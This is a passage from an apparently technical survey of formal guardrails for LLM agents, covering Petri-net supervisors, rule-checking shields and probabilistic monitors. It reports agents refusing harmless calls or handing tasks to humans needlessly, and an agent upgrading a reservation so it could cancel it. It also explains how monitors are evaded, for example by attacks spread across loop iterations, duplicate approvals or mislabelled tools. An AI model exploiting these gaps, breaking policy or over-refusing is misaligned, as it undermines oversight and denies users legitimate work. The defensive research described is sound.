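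Unlike the reach-avoid condition, the weaker condition guarantees exactly one maximally permissive supervisor if any safe and nonblocking supervisor exists. This is because two safe and nonblocking supervisors can be merged by allowing whatever either allows, and the merged supervisor still leaves a path to T from every state it reaches.

### Approvals that a deployment uses up

Gu and Zhu describe the agent's state with a *Petri net*, a diagram made of *places*, which hold marks, and *transitions*, which move them. A transition is enabled when each of its input places holds enough marks. When it fires, it removes those marks and adds marks to its output places. The distribution of marks over all the places is the state. (Most of the literature calls the marks tokens, but Gu and Zhu avoid the word because it also means the units of text that language models process.)

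In such a net, a person's approval adds one mark to a place called "approved", and each deployment removes one. The number of marks there is always

marks in "approved" = marks at the start + approvals given − deployments started

A place cannot hold fewer than zero marks, so if it starts empty, deployments can never outnumber approvals, however many of either there are. This follows from the structure of the net alone, without solving any game. A finite list of states could not enforce this rule in general, because the designer would have to fix the maximum number of unused approvals in advance.

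Many programs instead store approval as an "approved" flag and check it before each deployment. In a Petri net, this corresponds to a transition that takes the mark and immediately puts it back. One approval then permits any number of deployments, so an attacker who gets the agent to repeat an approved call succeeds every time. A mark can also carry data, called its *colour*. If the approval mark carries a cryptographic hash of the approved patch, and the deployment requires a matching hash, nobody can use the approval for a different patch.

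Agents repeat calls even without an attacker. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, ran agents from three model families on 282 high-risk actions whose outcome was left uncertain. Across 10,152 runs, the agents proposed an equivalent call again in 39.8% of cases. The rate was 58% when the confirmation of success was lost, 46% after a timeout, and 24% after a delegation or restart.

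Giving each permission a single-use identifier does not solve this. Suppose a user confirms one transfer of $500. The system issues a single-use permission and the transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement is lost. The agent asks again, the system issues a new permission under a new identifier, and the $500 is sent twice. In Petri-net terms, one human decision has produced two marks. In the experiment, a system that tracked only identifiers issued a new permission for each of the 4,036 repeated proposals.

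Xu and colleagues prevent this by keeping a permanent record of each confirmed action and how often the agent may carry it out. A repeated request returns the existing record instead of creating a new one. Neither of the two versions they tested allowed a duplicate transfer or any other duplicate effect. The method depends on recognising when two differently worded calls would do the same thing. On a separate set of 324 equivalent pairs, rules written for each tool reduced the share of missed pairs from 13.9% to 0.9%.

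### Four checks on every proposal

Gu and Zhu call their shield an *execution harness*. It holds the Petri net and carries out a tool call only if the proposal passes four checks:

1. The proposal names a controllable transition in the net. A program called the interface translates the model's text into a transition and rejects text that matches none.
2. A validator accepts the details that the net does not record, for example by comparing a recipient with a list of permitted ones.
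3. The transition is enabled, so the marks it needs are present.
4. The supervisor permits the transition in the current state.

None of these checks depends on whether a text looks malicious. A request to deploy without approval fails the third check however it is worded, because the "approved" place is empty. The model receives each refusal as an error message and may then propose something else.

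The net models test results, human decisions and incidents as uncontrollable transitions, and the harness fires each one when it observes the corresponding event. If it observes an event that matches no enabled transition, the net may no longer describe the real system, so the harness stops admitting calls and alerts a person.

The fourth check deals with actions that are possible now but would allow a failure later. To compute it, Gu and Zhu use a fixed point like the one for safety games. (They write B for the failure set and F for the finished states, which are F and T here.) The computation starts with every reachable state outside F:

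W₀ = all reachable states outside F
Wₙ₊₁ = Wₙ without the states from which some uncontrollable event leads out of Wₙ

The supervisor can always refuse every action and leave the system in its current state, so this rule, unlike the controllable predecessor, does not require each state to have a good action.

The resulting set is safe, but it may contain states from which the agent can never finish. The next step removes every state that has no path to T within the remaining set. This may leave another state with an uncontrollable event leading out of the set, so the two steps alternate until neither removes anything. The supervisor then permits exactly the controllable transitions that stay inside the final set. This supervisor is maximally permissive if the starting state is in the set; otherwise, no safe and nonblocking supervisor exists.

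The harness does this work before the agent runs, then only looks up the answer for the current state. With n states and e kinds of event, the classical algorithm takes time proportional to n²e in the worst case. Hausmann and colleagues lowered the bound to the larger of n² and ne.

### Why a rollout needs a separate publish step

The release net has 20 places and 18 transitions. It starts with one task, one reviewer, one scheduled release slot and no incident. The tests and the scan can run in either order, and the agent requests a review after a favourable verdict. Starting the rollout consumes the approval and the slot.

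An incident can freeze releases at any moment. F contains the states in which a release went live during a freeze. T contains the states in which a release went live properly, the tests or the review stopped the task, or the agent aborted the rollout. A rollout can start only when no freeze is in force, but a freeze may begin before the rollout completes.

Gu and Zhu computed the supervisor for five versions of this net. In the first three, they optimistically assumed that the supervisor can prevent a rollout from completing after it has started.

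| Version of the net | Reachable states | Safe | Safe and able to finish | Reached under supervision | Can deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-phase rollout, supervisor can block completion | 27 | 26 | 22 | 20 | no |
| The same, with an abort action | 28 | 27 | 25 | 20 | no |
| The same, with an abort action and freezes that can end | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 | yes |
| The same, but a started rollout completes by itself | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | no |
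| Two-phase rollout with a separate publish step | 32 | 30 | 30 | 30 | yes |

In the first version, a freeze never ends, so an agent that holds an unused approval when one begins can't deploy. It has no other way to finish, because the abort action only applies to a rollout that has already started. An incident may follow any approval, so the supervisor has to prevent approvals altogether. Once freezes can end, the agent can wait and deploy later.

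The fourth version drops the optimistic assumption. In practice, the deployment infrastructure completes a rollout without the agent's approval, so completion is an uncontrollable event. Suppose a rollout has started with no freeze in force. If an incident then begins and the rollout completes, the release goes live during the resulting freeze, and the supervisor cannot block either event. Both states with a rollout under way, with and without a freeze, therefore belong to the backward reachable set, so every safe supervisor must block the start of a rollout. The abort action does not help, because the rollout may complete before the agent can abort it.

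The two states with an unused approval then have no path to T, so the number of remaining states falls from 26 to 24. The supervisor avoids these two states by preventing the reviewer from approving, which is hardly realistic. When Gu and Zhu also make the test verdicts and the review uncontrollable, only the six finished states remain. The starting state is not among them, so no safe and nonblocking supervisor exists.

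This is the payment agent's problem with a queued payment in a more realistic setting. The fault lies in the deployment mechanism, so a better prompt or a more careful model would not fix it. Gu and Zhu fix it by splitting the rollout into two steps: the infrastructure completes the rollout only to a staging area, and a separate "publish" action, which the supervisor can refuse, makes the release live. If a freeze begins between the two steps, the supervisor blocks publishing until the freeze ends. Of the 32 reachable states, only the two in F are excluded, and the result holds even when verdicts and reviews are uncontrollable.

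The only enabled action the final supervisor blocks is publishing during a freeze, a rule that an engineer could have written by hand. The computation is more useful for the fourth version, where it shows that no set of rules would have been enough and identifies the event responsible.

The repaired net also shows that nonblocking does not guarantee that the task finishes. If a release is staged when a freeze begins, it can no longer be aborted and can finish only after the freeze ends. An attacker who could prolong the freeze forever would keep the task unfinished without ever causing a failure. Gu and Zhu prove that the agent finishes with probability one if the model and the environment choose at random, with fixed probabilities in each state that are positive for every permitted move, but a hostile model or environment need not choose this way.

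### A test with injected instructions

To test the admission rule, Gu and Zhu replaced the language model with a script that normally proposed the correct next step. An injected instruction made the script propose a deployment immediately, with a probability that they varied from 0 to 0.5. The script also proposed a legitimate step two places too early with probability 0.15, as a confused agent might. They ran 10,000 episodes at each setting and compared the harness with an unprotected agent and with a classifier that missed either 10% or 30% of injected proposals.

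Under the harness, the agent made no unauthorised deployments and completed every task. The harness refused about 1.5 benign proposals per episode, in addition to the injections. With the classifier, about 15% of episodes ended in an unauthorised deployment even when there were no injections, because the classifier checked only for malicious content and let premature deployments through.

The zero follows from the design of the net, which does not enable a deployment without an approval. The experiment confirms that the rule works, but it does not measure how a real model behaves after a refusal. The script included no incidents, so it never tested the supervisor. A suitable test would inject an instruction to publish while a staged release is frozen, because the net enables publishing then and only the fourth check stops it.

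### The cost of a refusal

In classical supervisory control, a disabled event does not happen. A language model that receives a refusal usually tries again, and every attempt requires another call to the model. A supervisor that refuses as little as possible in each state can therefore cause more refusals over a whole task than a stricter one would.

Gu and Zhu show this with a small example. At the start, an agent proposes entering a room with probability a and going directly to its goal with probability 1 − a. In the room, it proposes a failure-causing action with probability b and leaving for the goal with probability 1 − b.

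The room itself is safe, because the supervisor can refuse the failing action there. The maximally permissive supervisor therefore lets the agent in. The agent always needs one call at the start. With probability a it then enters the room, where it needs 1/(1 − b) calls on average before it proposes to leave. A stricter supervisor refuses entry and waits until the agent proposes the direct route. The expected numbers of calls are

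maximally permissive: 1 + a/(1 − b)
stricter: 1/(1 − a)

The stricter supervisor needs fewer calls than the maximally permissive one whenever b is greater than a. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, the stricter supervisor needs 2 calls and the maximally permissive one needs 51. The ratio of the second count to the first grows without limit as b approaches 1. A repeated injected instruction to take the forbidden action could bring b this close to 1.

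When the number of calls is limited, the extra calls can make tasks fail. With a limit of ten, the agent in this example runs out of calls before finishing in about 46% of runs under the maximally permissive supervisor and in about 0.1% under the stricter one.

To find the cheapest safe supervisor, Gu and Zhu need a *proposer model*, an estimate of how likely the agent is to propose each action in each state. Let J(s) be the lowest expected cost of finishing from state s. A refusal costs 1 and an admitted call costs c, where c = 1 counts all calls and c = 0 counts only refusals. Among the actions that the maximally permissive supervisor allows, the cheapest supervisor admits those with

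J(next state) ≤ J(s) + 1 − c

This is the *threshold rule*. Refusing an action has an expected cost of 1 + J(s), while admitting it has an expected cost of c + J(next state). When all calls count, the supervisor refuses an action exactly when it would increase the expected number of calls the agent needs to finish. In the example above, J is 2 at the start and 100 in the room, so the supervisor refuses entry.

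The rule only removes actions from a supervisor that is already safe, so a wrong proposer model cannot make the supervisor unsafe, but it can increase the number of calls needed. If the true values are a = 0.99 and b = 0.01 but the designer estimates 0.5 and 0.99, the rule selects the stricter supervisor, which needs 100 calls, while the maximally permissive one needs 2.

For the release agent, the rule decides whether the tests may run before the scan. Suppose an injected instruction takes effect once the tests have run, so that the agent then asks to deploy with probability h and proposes the scan otherwise. Requiring the scan first avoids these requests, but the supervisor must then refuse the tests whenever the agent proposes them too early. Before either check has run, the agent proposes each with probability 0.425 and something unusable with probability 0.15. After the scan, it proposes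 the tests with probability 0.85. Requiring the scan first saves refusals if

1/(1 − h) − 1/0.85 > 1/0.425

which holds when h is greater than 43/60, or about 0.72. At h = 0.9, the injected requests add 4.4 expected refusals under the maximally permissive supervisor and 1.2 under the cheapest one. At h = 0.98 the figures are 24.4 and 1.2. One extra place in the net enforces the order: the scan adds a mark to it, and the tests need that mark.

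These savings assume that the agent draws from the same probabilities after every refusal and does not know which actions the supervisor permits, whereas real agents respond to the information in a refusal. Xu and colleagues tested agents on 100 attacked tasks and found that structured feedback about a refusal raised safe completions from 9 to 37, and that replanning based on the reason for the refusal raised them to 55. An informative error message may therefore save more calls than a carefully chosen order of steps. Refusals can also reveal information to an attacker, but that problem falls under the topic of hidden information.

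### From the net to the running system

The safety proof covers the Petri net, an abstraction of the real files, credentials and services. Gu and Zhu prove that the running system is also safe if four assumptions hold, the fourth of which has two parts. For each assumption, they give a failure that can occur if a designer drops it.

| Assumption | What must be true | What can go wrong without it |
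|---|---|---|
| A1, initial correspondence | The net's starting marks match the real situation | The net starts with an approval that no human gave |
| A2, step simulation | Each real step has the effect that the net records | The interface treats a call that deletes the production database as one that deletes the staging database |
| A3, safety reflection | Every state outside F is safe in reality | F omits the states in which a credential has leaked |
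| A4(a), complete mediation of actions | Every consequential action passes the four checks | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a shell |
| A4(b), complete mediation of events | The net registers every relevant outside event | An incident freezes releases, but the harness never learns of it and admits a release |

A1 and A3 depend on how carefully the designer writes the net. For A4(a), the designer can confine the agent to a sandbox and leave the credentials with a trusted program, so the agent cannot use the tools on its own.

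No sandbox can ensure A4(b), because an incident starts outside the agent. The alarm for unexpected events does not help with unreported incidents, or with late reports, since a late event still matches an enabled transition. Gu and Zhu suggest that the harness query the source of freezes before it admits a release.

Even then, A2 requires that no outside event occur between the harness's decision and the action's effect. If an incident begins just after the query, the release may still go live during a freeze. Xu and colleagues point out that a permissions record and an external tool generally cannot update in one indivisible step. Their system records the admission first and then retries with the same identification key, so that a suitable tool will not repeat a completed action. A freeze could still begin in the gap, so the publishing service would have to check for one itself at the moment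 of release.

Gu and Zhu consider the interface the part most prone to error in practice. Xu and colleagues measured how often a similar system fails when its trusted descriptions are wrong. With correct descriptions, none of 9,584 security test cases led to an unsafe action. When they labelled tools that change things as read-only, 9,302 cases did. A proof about the net does not protect against such a mistake, because the supervisor bases its decision on the described action, while the tool performs a different one.

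Some attacks succeed even when all four assumptions hold. The net and the supervisor control which actions occur, in what order and how often, but not the content of a permitted action. An agent may deploy a patch that contains a backdoor, or send a permitted message to a recipient chosen by the attacker. Gu and Zhu leave the checking of such content to the validator, which they do not analyse. They also exclude data leaks through permitted calls and cases where a person approves a malicious patch. Such an approval puts a genuine mark in the net, which the agent can use like any other.

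## Rules checked at each tool call: MENTOR, Soteria and proof-constrained actions

Gu and Zhu wrote the rules for their release agent directly as a Petri net. But most organisations keep their rules in manuals written for people, so someone has to translate them into logic before a shield can enforce them. Three systems from 2026 check each tool call against such rules. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi et al., 2026) turns a manual into a game between the agent and its environment. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) verifies a whole plan before the agent acts and then monitors each call. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes executable proof-constrained action (ePCA), in which the agent must submit each action as structured data and a solver checks it against fixed constraints.

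| | MENTOR | Soteria | ePCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Language models translate the manual and test the result | A language model drafts them and people correct them | Experts write them by hand |
| Form of the rules | Temporal logic, plus constraints on arguments | Contracts for tools, plus first-order rules over the record of calls | First-order constraints on the state |
| Does the check look beyond the next call? | Yes, by solving a game | The plan check does, the monitor does not | No |

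### A travel manual as a game

The running example in *MENTOR* is a manual for booking business trips, which requires the agent to check the distance before any booking. Anand and colleagues write this rule in *linear temporal logic*, which extends ordinary logic with operators for the order of events:

not (book train(x, y) or book flight(x, y)) W check distance(x, y)

The operator W ("weak until") means the left side must hold until the right side becomes true, or throughout if it never does. The agent therefore may not book a trip from x to y until it has checked the distance from x to y. The rule applies to each route separately, so checking Toronto–Chicago does not permit the agent to book Toronto–Montreal.

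An agent that does nothing satisfies this rule, so a second rule requires a successful booking before the task ends. An unmet requirement of this kind is called an *open duty*. A third rule forbids flights on a route once the agent has learned that the route is shorter than 500 km.

Temporal logic works with yes-or-no facts, so it is awkward for tool-call arguments such as prices or names. MENTOR checks these with an *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether a set of constraints on numbers, text and other data has a solution. For example, a constraint may let the agent book business class only if the user has an urgent reason and no economy seat is left. When a call violates a constraint, the solver searches for permitted values, and the shield suggests the corrected call.

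MENTOR compiles the temporal rules into a game in which the agent chooses a call and the environment chooses its result. Each state records what the remaining calls must satisfy. Solving the game identifies the unsafe calls in each state, which break a rule at once or make a later violation unavoidable, and the calls that make progress on an unmet duty. At the start, the distance check makes progress, and both booking calls are unsafe. Ending the task is also unsafe because a booking is still due.

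Anand and colleagues define a call as safe if some compliant way to finish the task still exists after it. This is closer to the nonblocking condition of supervisory control than to a reach-avoid win, because the agent could still fail to finish, for example if an airline rejected every booking. On the main benchmark, the shield also lets the agent end the task after 25 calls even if duties remain open, so it does not guarantee that the agent fulfills them.

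When MENTOR blocks a call, it returns the text of the rule and a call to make instead, such as the distance check for Toronto and Chicago. If the developer can access the model's word probabilities, a second version of the shield can adjust them while the model writes the call. It gives zero probability to text that can only continue into an unsafe tool name and raises the probability of calls that make progress.

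Guidance matters because an agent that receives only refusals may never finish. In one airline task, a competing guardrail that uses a language model as a judge refused 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it misapplied a rule about user confirmation. AgentSpec, a rule-based competitor, blocked a forbidden business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but 5 runs ended without any flight. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a guardrail that blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still finished under 5% of their tasks correctly and without a violation, because they turned to other unsafe routes.

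Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed in compliance with the manual in all five runs. The main benchmark, MANTRA, has 191 tasks in four domains. With the shield, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 55% to 64% on airline tasks and from 23% to 26% on retail tasks. On a second benchmark, the small open model Llama 3.1 improved from 0% to 76% on banking tasks and from 0% to 85% on healthcare tasks.

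These scores do not separate wrong refusals from other failures, but one result suggests that some refusals were wrong. In one MANTRA domain, five of the six shielded agents completed exactly 86% of tasks at least once in five runs, although GPT-5.4 mini had reached 95% without a shield. Agents of such different ability would probably not get the same score by chance, so an error in the rules may have made some tasks hard to complete. The number of such tasks is small, because the version that changes word probabilities reached 91% with two of the agents.

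### Plans verified before the first call

Soteria's rules range over the *trace*, the record of all calls with their arguments and results. One of them says that the agent must look up a reservation before cancelling it:

for every call c₁ that cancels reservation x, there is a call c₂ that looks up reservation x′, with c₂ before c₁ and x = x′

This is an ordering rule like the one about distances, but first-order logic can also relate the data in different calls. For example, another rule requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. Each tool also has a *contract*, with a precondition that restricts the inputs and a postcondition that describes the result. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount as input and a confirmation number in the result.

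Before the agent calls any tool, it writes a plan as a graph of steps and conditions. The program verifier Dafny then checks that every call meets its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path through it obeys the rules. In the paper's example, a plan looks up a reservation, computes the time since booking and cancels if it is at most 24 hours. The airline also requires a check that the passenger has not already flown any of the flights. The plan omits this check, so Dafny rejects it and reports the broken rule. The model then revises the plan, with up to eight retries.

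The verifier checks the plan against every result that the contracts allow. A fully verified plan is therefore a winning strategy against any environment that satisfies the contracts, provided that a justified refusal counts as finishing. Including justified refusals in T is the same choice as including handovers to a human in the payment game.

Some plans fail verification, and the model may depart from one that passes, so a monitor also checks each tool call. It adds the proposed call to the trace and refuses it if a rule would then fail. This one-step check is enough for the cancellation rule, because only the agent's own call can break it. But refusing calls cannot make an agent carry out a duty, such as reading a file back after writing it. The monitor checks such duties when the task ends, after the agent has written the file, whereas the verified plan includes the read in advance.

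He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models and found no rule violations, while every other method had violations in at least 7% of tasks. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of airline tasks and 90.4% of retail tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% and 46.5% for the best competing methods. The monitor was needed to eliminate violations. With verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4 mini committed 12 violations in 50 airline tasks.

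He and colleagues scored violations with the same rules that the monitor enforces, so their count of zero would miss any violation of a rule they had left out. The gain in completed tasks is also less certain for weaker models. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4 mini and only three planning retries, Soteria completed 50.8% of airline tasks without a violation and AgentSpec completed 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

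The paper does not score false refusals separately, but it measures excessive caution. Without a guardrail, Opus 4.6 made the required change in only 57% of the retail tasks that needed one and passed 23 tasks to a human. With Soteria, it made the change every time. On a benchmark of long office and file tasks, Opus completed 18.6% with Soteria. Without a guardrail it completed 30.2%, but only 11.6% without a violation. Both this evaluation and the one in *MENTOR* mainly test agents that skip or misread rules, not agents under prompt injection attack.

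### An induction proof with one player

Wu, Zhang and colleagues treat the language model itself as an adversary that knows all the rules, and they ignore its explanations. The agent must state its action in a fixed format, which an ordinary program translates into a logical constraint. An SMT solver then looks for values that satisfy the current state, the action and the safety axioms together. If none exist, the system refuses the action.

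Their main example is a transfer limit. The state consists of the total amount sent o, the daily limit ℓ and the agent's privilege level p, which start at 0, 500 and 1. The axioms are

o ≤ ℓ
if ℓ ≠ 500, then p ≥ 10

Suppose a hijacked agent tries to send 550 in two transfers. The first, of 300, passes, but the second, of 250, would make o = 550, which contradicts the first axiom. Trying to raise the limit instead violates the second axiom.

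Wu, Zhang and colleagues prove by induction that the agent can never bring the system into a state that violates the axioms. They assume that every action passes the check, that the agent cannot alter the axioms or the recorded state, and that each action has exactly the effect its formal description gives. The proof runs as follows:

1. The starting state satisfies the axioms, because experts have confirmed this.
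2. Suppose the state after k steps satisfies them, and the agent proposes another action.
3. If the solver finds no solution, the system blocks the action. The state stays the same, so it still satisfies the axioms.
4. If the solver finds a solution, the action takes place with the effect that the solver verified, so the new state satisfies the axioms too.

The conclusion follows for every finite sequence of actions, but the underlying model has only one player. Its transition function maps a state and an agent's action to a single next state, so the environment has no moves of its own.

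Suppose the agent has sent 480 and the bank then charges a fee of 30 that counts towards the limit, bringing the total to 510. The solver never ran because the agent proposed nothing. Step 3 fails because refusing an action no longer guarantees that the state stays the same. For the same reason, the solver would accept "queue" in the payment game, like any filter that checks only one step ahead.

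Step 4 has a related weakness. The solver accepts an action if at least one result satisfies the axioms, whereas the controllable predecessor requires all results to satisfy them. The two conditions agree only when each action has a single result. If queueing and clearing were one action that could end in state 3 or state 4, the solver would find state 3 and accept the action. The designer can fix this by having the solver search for a result that violates the axioms and accept the action only if there is none.

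When some events are uncontrollable, the designer must strengthen the axioms so that they describe a set inside the safety region that no uncontrollable event leaves. The proof then works again. For example, if the bank can charge at most 30 a day, the designer can require that o plus the fees still possible that day never exceed 500. The agent may then send at most 470 until the bank has charged the fee. The supervisor computation in the previous section finds the largest set that meets this condition, and if the starting state lies outside it, no choice of axioms will help.

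In the transfer tests, ePCA blocked every attack with five different models and refused no legitimate transfer. The lack of false refusals follows from the test design, which defined legitimate transfers as those that satisfied the constraints. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs. Rules that considered each transfer separately blocked only half of the attacks with four of the five models, and language-model judges blocked between 43% and 100%. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision on average, while a judge took about 15 seconds. Wu, Zhang and colleagues describe the tests as illustrations of the mechanism.

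### Safe tasks, unsafe loops

The transfer limit works only if the total carries over from one task to the next. If each new task starts with o = 0, an agent can send 400 in each of three tasks and move 1,200 without failing a check. The checks are sound within each task, but from the second task onwards the recorded starting state differs from the real one. This violates initial correspondence, the first of Gu and Zhu's assumptions.

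*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for agents that run in a loop. Given one goal, such an agent repeatedly finds work, does it and saves what it has learned. Its memory persists across iterations, but common safeguards reset their own state. An attacker can therefore spread an attack over several iterations, for example by storing harmless-looking fragments that become dangerous only in combination.

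Their central result is that a per-task monitor raises alarms at the same rate in attacks and harmless runs if everything it sees during the whole run, including recalled memories, has the same probability distribution in both. If it catches 99% of these attacks, it also raises an alarm in 99% of the matching harmless runs, however capable it is. Resetting the monitor does not by itself make the distributions match, because the fragments may be visible when the agent recalls them. An outer monitor can do better only if it has evidence that the per-task monitor lacks, such as a record that someone rejected the same request earlier.

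Their system, LoopHarness, keeps several kinds of record across iterations:

- rejected requests, and when later approvals were issued
- the source and integrity of each memory
- evidence of earlier attacks
- the number of risky irreversible actions
- how often the agent has completed each task

A risk score that fades with time is not enough to stop delayed attacks. Suppose an attack raises the score to 0.8, the score falls by 30% per iteration, and the system blocks sensitive actions while the score is at least 0.5. The score is 0.56 after one quiet iteration and 0.39 after two. In the experiment, attacks never succeeded after one quiet iteration but succeeded in 97.0% of cases after two. When LoopHarness kept the score at 0.8, no attacks succeeded.

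The main evaluation paired 1,000 attacked runs with clean ones, using 200 ordinary tasks from the benchmark Agent-SafetyBench. The two runs in each pair had the same target task and differed only in the outer record that made the action a violation, such as the date of an approval. Attacks succeeded in 88.4% to 97.6% of runs under the comparison systems and in 0.1% under LoopHarness, which still completed 96.9% of the clean target tasks. The gap is large partly because Wu, Jia and colleagues designed these attacks around evidence that the comparison systems do not keep. When attacks also left traces within a single task, their success rate over ten iterations was 6.2% with only the per-task safeguards and 0% with LoopHarness.

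Permanent records also give an attacker a way to stop the agent. When the attacker aimed only to raise the risk score and keep it high, the agent never completed the full set of tasks with LoopHarness, but did so in every run with the per-task safeguards alone. With LoopHarness, the agent stayed safe but lost the reach-avoid game because it did not finish its tasks. Wu, Jia and colleagues conclude that an authorised person needs a way to clear the record, which the tested system lacked.

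### Errors in translating the rules

A shield enforces the rules as written, so if a rule is mistranslated, the shield guarantees compliance with the wrong rule. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. This range does not give an error rate for MENTOR or Soteria, because it comes from a single benchmark and a different formal language. The review rates the certainty of most of its main findings as very low.

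Anand and colleagues try to catch translation errors by having one model translate the manual into rules while another writes example traces and labels them compliant or noncompliant. A program compares the rules' verdicts with the labels, and the models revise whichever is wrong. Agreement does not prove that the rules are correct, since both models may misread the same sentence. The choice of translator makes a large difference. On one MANTRA domain, the agent Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 64% of tasks with rules written by Claude Opus 5, but on only 34% with rules written by Qwen3.8.

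MENTOR also needs a language model while the agent runs, to turn the task description and free-text results into facts for the game. With GPT-4.1 in this role, Qwen3 completed 80% of tasks in another domain in all three runs. With five open models that had no special training for the role, it completed between 2% and 7%. These errors occurred without an attacker, but an attacker could also cause one, as with the invoice agent's translation function. If a web page caused the labelling model to record a 300 km route as longer than 500 km, the shield would allow a forbidden flight.

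He and colleagues checked their rules by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark, and still found wrong and missing ones when they audited the results. One of their examples points to another gap. The airline allows passengers to cancel business-class bookings, and an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class in order to cancel it. He and colleagues consider this a policy violation, but their formal rule requires only that an earlier lookup show business class. An agent could satisfy both of their cancellation rules by upgrading the reservation, looking it up again and confirming that the passenger had not flown.

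## ProbGuard: the probability of reaching an unsafe state

A shield based on a safety game refuses any action that could lead to F, however unlikely that is. In some settings this rules out almost every action. For example, a car in traffic can never exclude a collision if every other driver may do the worst possible thing. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead uses records of an agent's past behaviour to estimate how likely the agent is to reach F, and intervenes when the estimated risk is too high. It was first posted in August 2025 under the name Pro2Guard.

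### From traces to a Markov chain

An expert first chooses *predicates*, which are yes-or-no facts relevant to safety. For a household robot that must never run a microwave with a fork inside, two predicates are enough: whether the fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. The four combinations of answers are the states, and F contains the one in which both answers are yes.

The agent then performs many tasks while a program records which state follows which. From these counts, Wang and colleagues estimate a *discrete-time Markov chain*, which consists of a finite set of states and a probability P(s′ | s) for each step from a state s to a state s′. The probabilities of the steps out of a state add up to 1 and depend only on that state, not on how the system reached it. In the microwave example, when the fork was outside and the microwave was off, the next step turned the microwave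 on in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%.

A Markov chain has no players, so the agent's choices, the results of its tools and the behaviour of other people all contribute to the same probabilities.

Raw counts would give a probability of zero to any step that never occurred in the records, which could make F look unreachable. Wang and colleagues therefore add one to the count of every step that is possible at all, a correction known as Laplace smoothing:

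P(s′ | s) = (observed steps from s to s′ + 1) / (observed steps out of s + number of possible next states)

If a state has three possible successors, one of them a failure, and the failure never occurred in 100 steps, its estimated probability is 1/103, or about 1%.

### The reachability equations

Let p(s) be the probability that a run starting in state s ever enters F. These equations determine it:

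p(s) = 1 if s is in F
p(s) = 0 if no sequence of possible steps leads from s to F
p(s) = the sum over all s′ of P(s′ | s) · p(s′) otherwise

The last line takes an average over the possible next states, where a safety game takes the worst one.

Suppose an agent has a single working state. At each step it fails with probability 5%, completes the task with probability 20% and stays in the working state with probability 75%. The failure probability p from the working state then satisfies

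p = 0.05 · 1 + 0.20 · 0 + 0.75 · p

so p = 0.05/0.25 = 20%. Staying in the working state only postpones the outcome, so the result depends on how likely failure is relative to completion. A monitor that looked only one step ahead would report a risk of 5%. In a safety game where the attacker chooses the next step, the working state is already in the backward reachable set.

While the agent runs, the monitor translates each new situation into a state and finds the probability of staying safe, 1 − p. It intervenes if this probability is below a threshold θ. In the example, the probability of staying safe is 80%, so the monitor intervenes immediately with θ = 0.9 and never with θ = 0.7. To intervene, it can stop the agent, alert a person or add a warning to the model's prompt. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these responses guarantees that the agent will behave safely.

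Some traffic rules have deadlines, so a single snapshot of the road cannot show whether a car has broken them. For example, a car must start moving within a set time after the light turns green if the way is clear. The monitor handles such rules by adding a countdown to the state. The countdown starts when the light turns green and stops when the car moves. If it runs out, the system enters a failure state, so missing the deadline counts as reaching F.

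### How many observations the guarantee requires

The learned probabilities contain sampling error. Wang and colleagues limit it with a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) bound, which says that with probability at least 1 − δ, the failure probability computed from the learned chain is within ε of the true one. They take the required number of observations from an earlier theorem about Markov chains. For each state, the number of observed steps out of it must be at least

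(1.1 · B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2m/δ) · [1/4 − (d − 2ε/3)²]

Here m is the number of states, and d is the smallest distance between 1/2 and any estimated probability of a step out of the state. The factor B bounds how much small errors in individual steps can grow over many steps. In the example, B is 4 because the agent leaves the working state with probability 1/4 at each step.

For ε = δ = 0.05, the designer in the example needs to observe about 15,000 steps out of the working state. A run contains four such steps on average, so this takes about 3,800 runs. The designer could estimate the 20% failure probability equally well by counting failures in about 530 runs, but the larger sample also makes other probabilities computed from the chain reliable.

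For the same ε and δ, the microwave chain would need nearly 800 observed steps out of its first state, even if errors did not grow. Wang and colleagues seem to have observed far fewer, judging by the ratio 31/184.

The bound covers only sampling error. It assumes that the predicates capture everything in a run's past that affects its future, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover errors from poorly chosen predicates. Suppose half of all runs have a 2% risk of failure and the other half 38%, depending on something the predicates leave out. The chain assigns every run a 20% risk, and more data only makes that average more precise. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which also models agent runs as Markov chains ending in success or failure, therefore includes in its method a test of how well the chain fits the recorded runs.

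### Driving and household tests

For driving, Wang and colleagues tested the monitor in the Apollo simulator on seven scenarios that led to a collision or a traffic violation. They measured how long before the violation the monitor first warned of it. The comparison system, REDriver, measures how close the car is to breaking a rule instead of estimating a probability.

ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven scenarios at each of the thresholds 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. In one collision scenario, it warned an average of 12.6 seconds ahead at threshold 0.3, 23.0 seconds at 0.5 and 38.7 seconds at 0.7, while REDriver warned at most 1.7 seconds ahead. In another scenario, ProbGuard's warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead at the two lower thresholds, which is too late to be useful because the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to evaluate a driving state.

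Because every scenario ended in a violation, the test could not measure false alarms. A monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every drive would have had the longest warning times. The test also did not measure how many violations the warnings would have prevented.

The household tests did measure prevention. A simulated agent performed tasks from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark with safety rules about household objects. The thresholds in these results appear to be the highest risk the monitor allows, so a lower threshold is stricter here.

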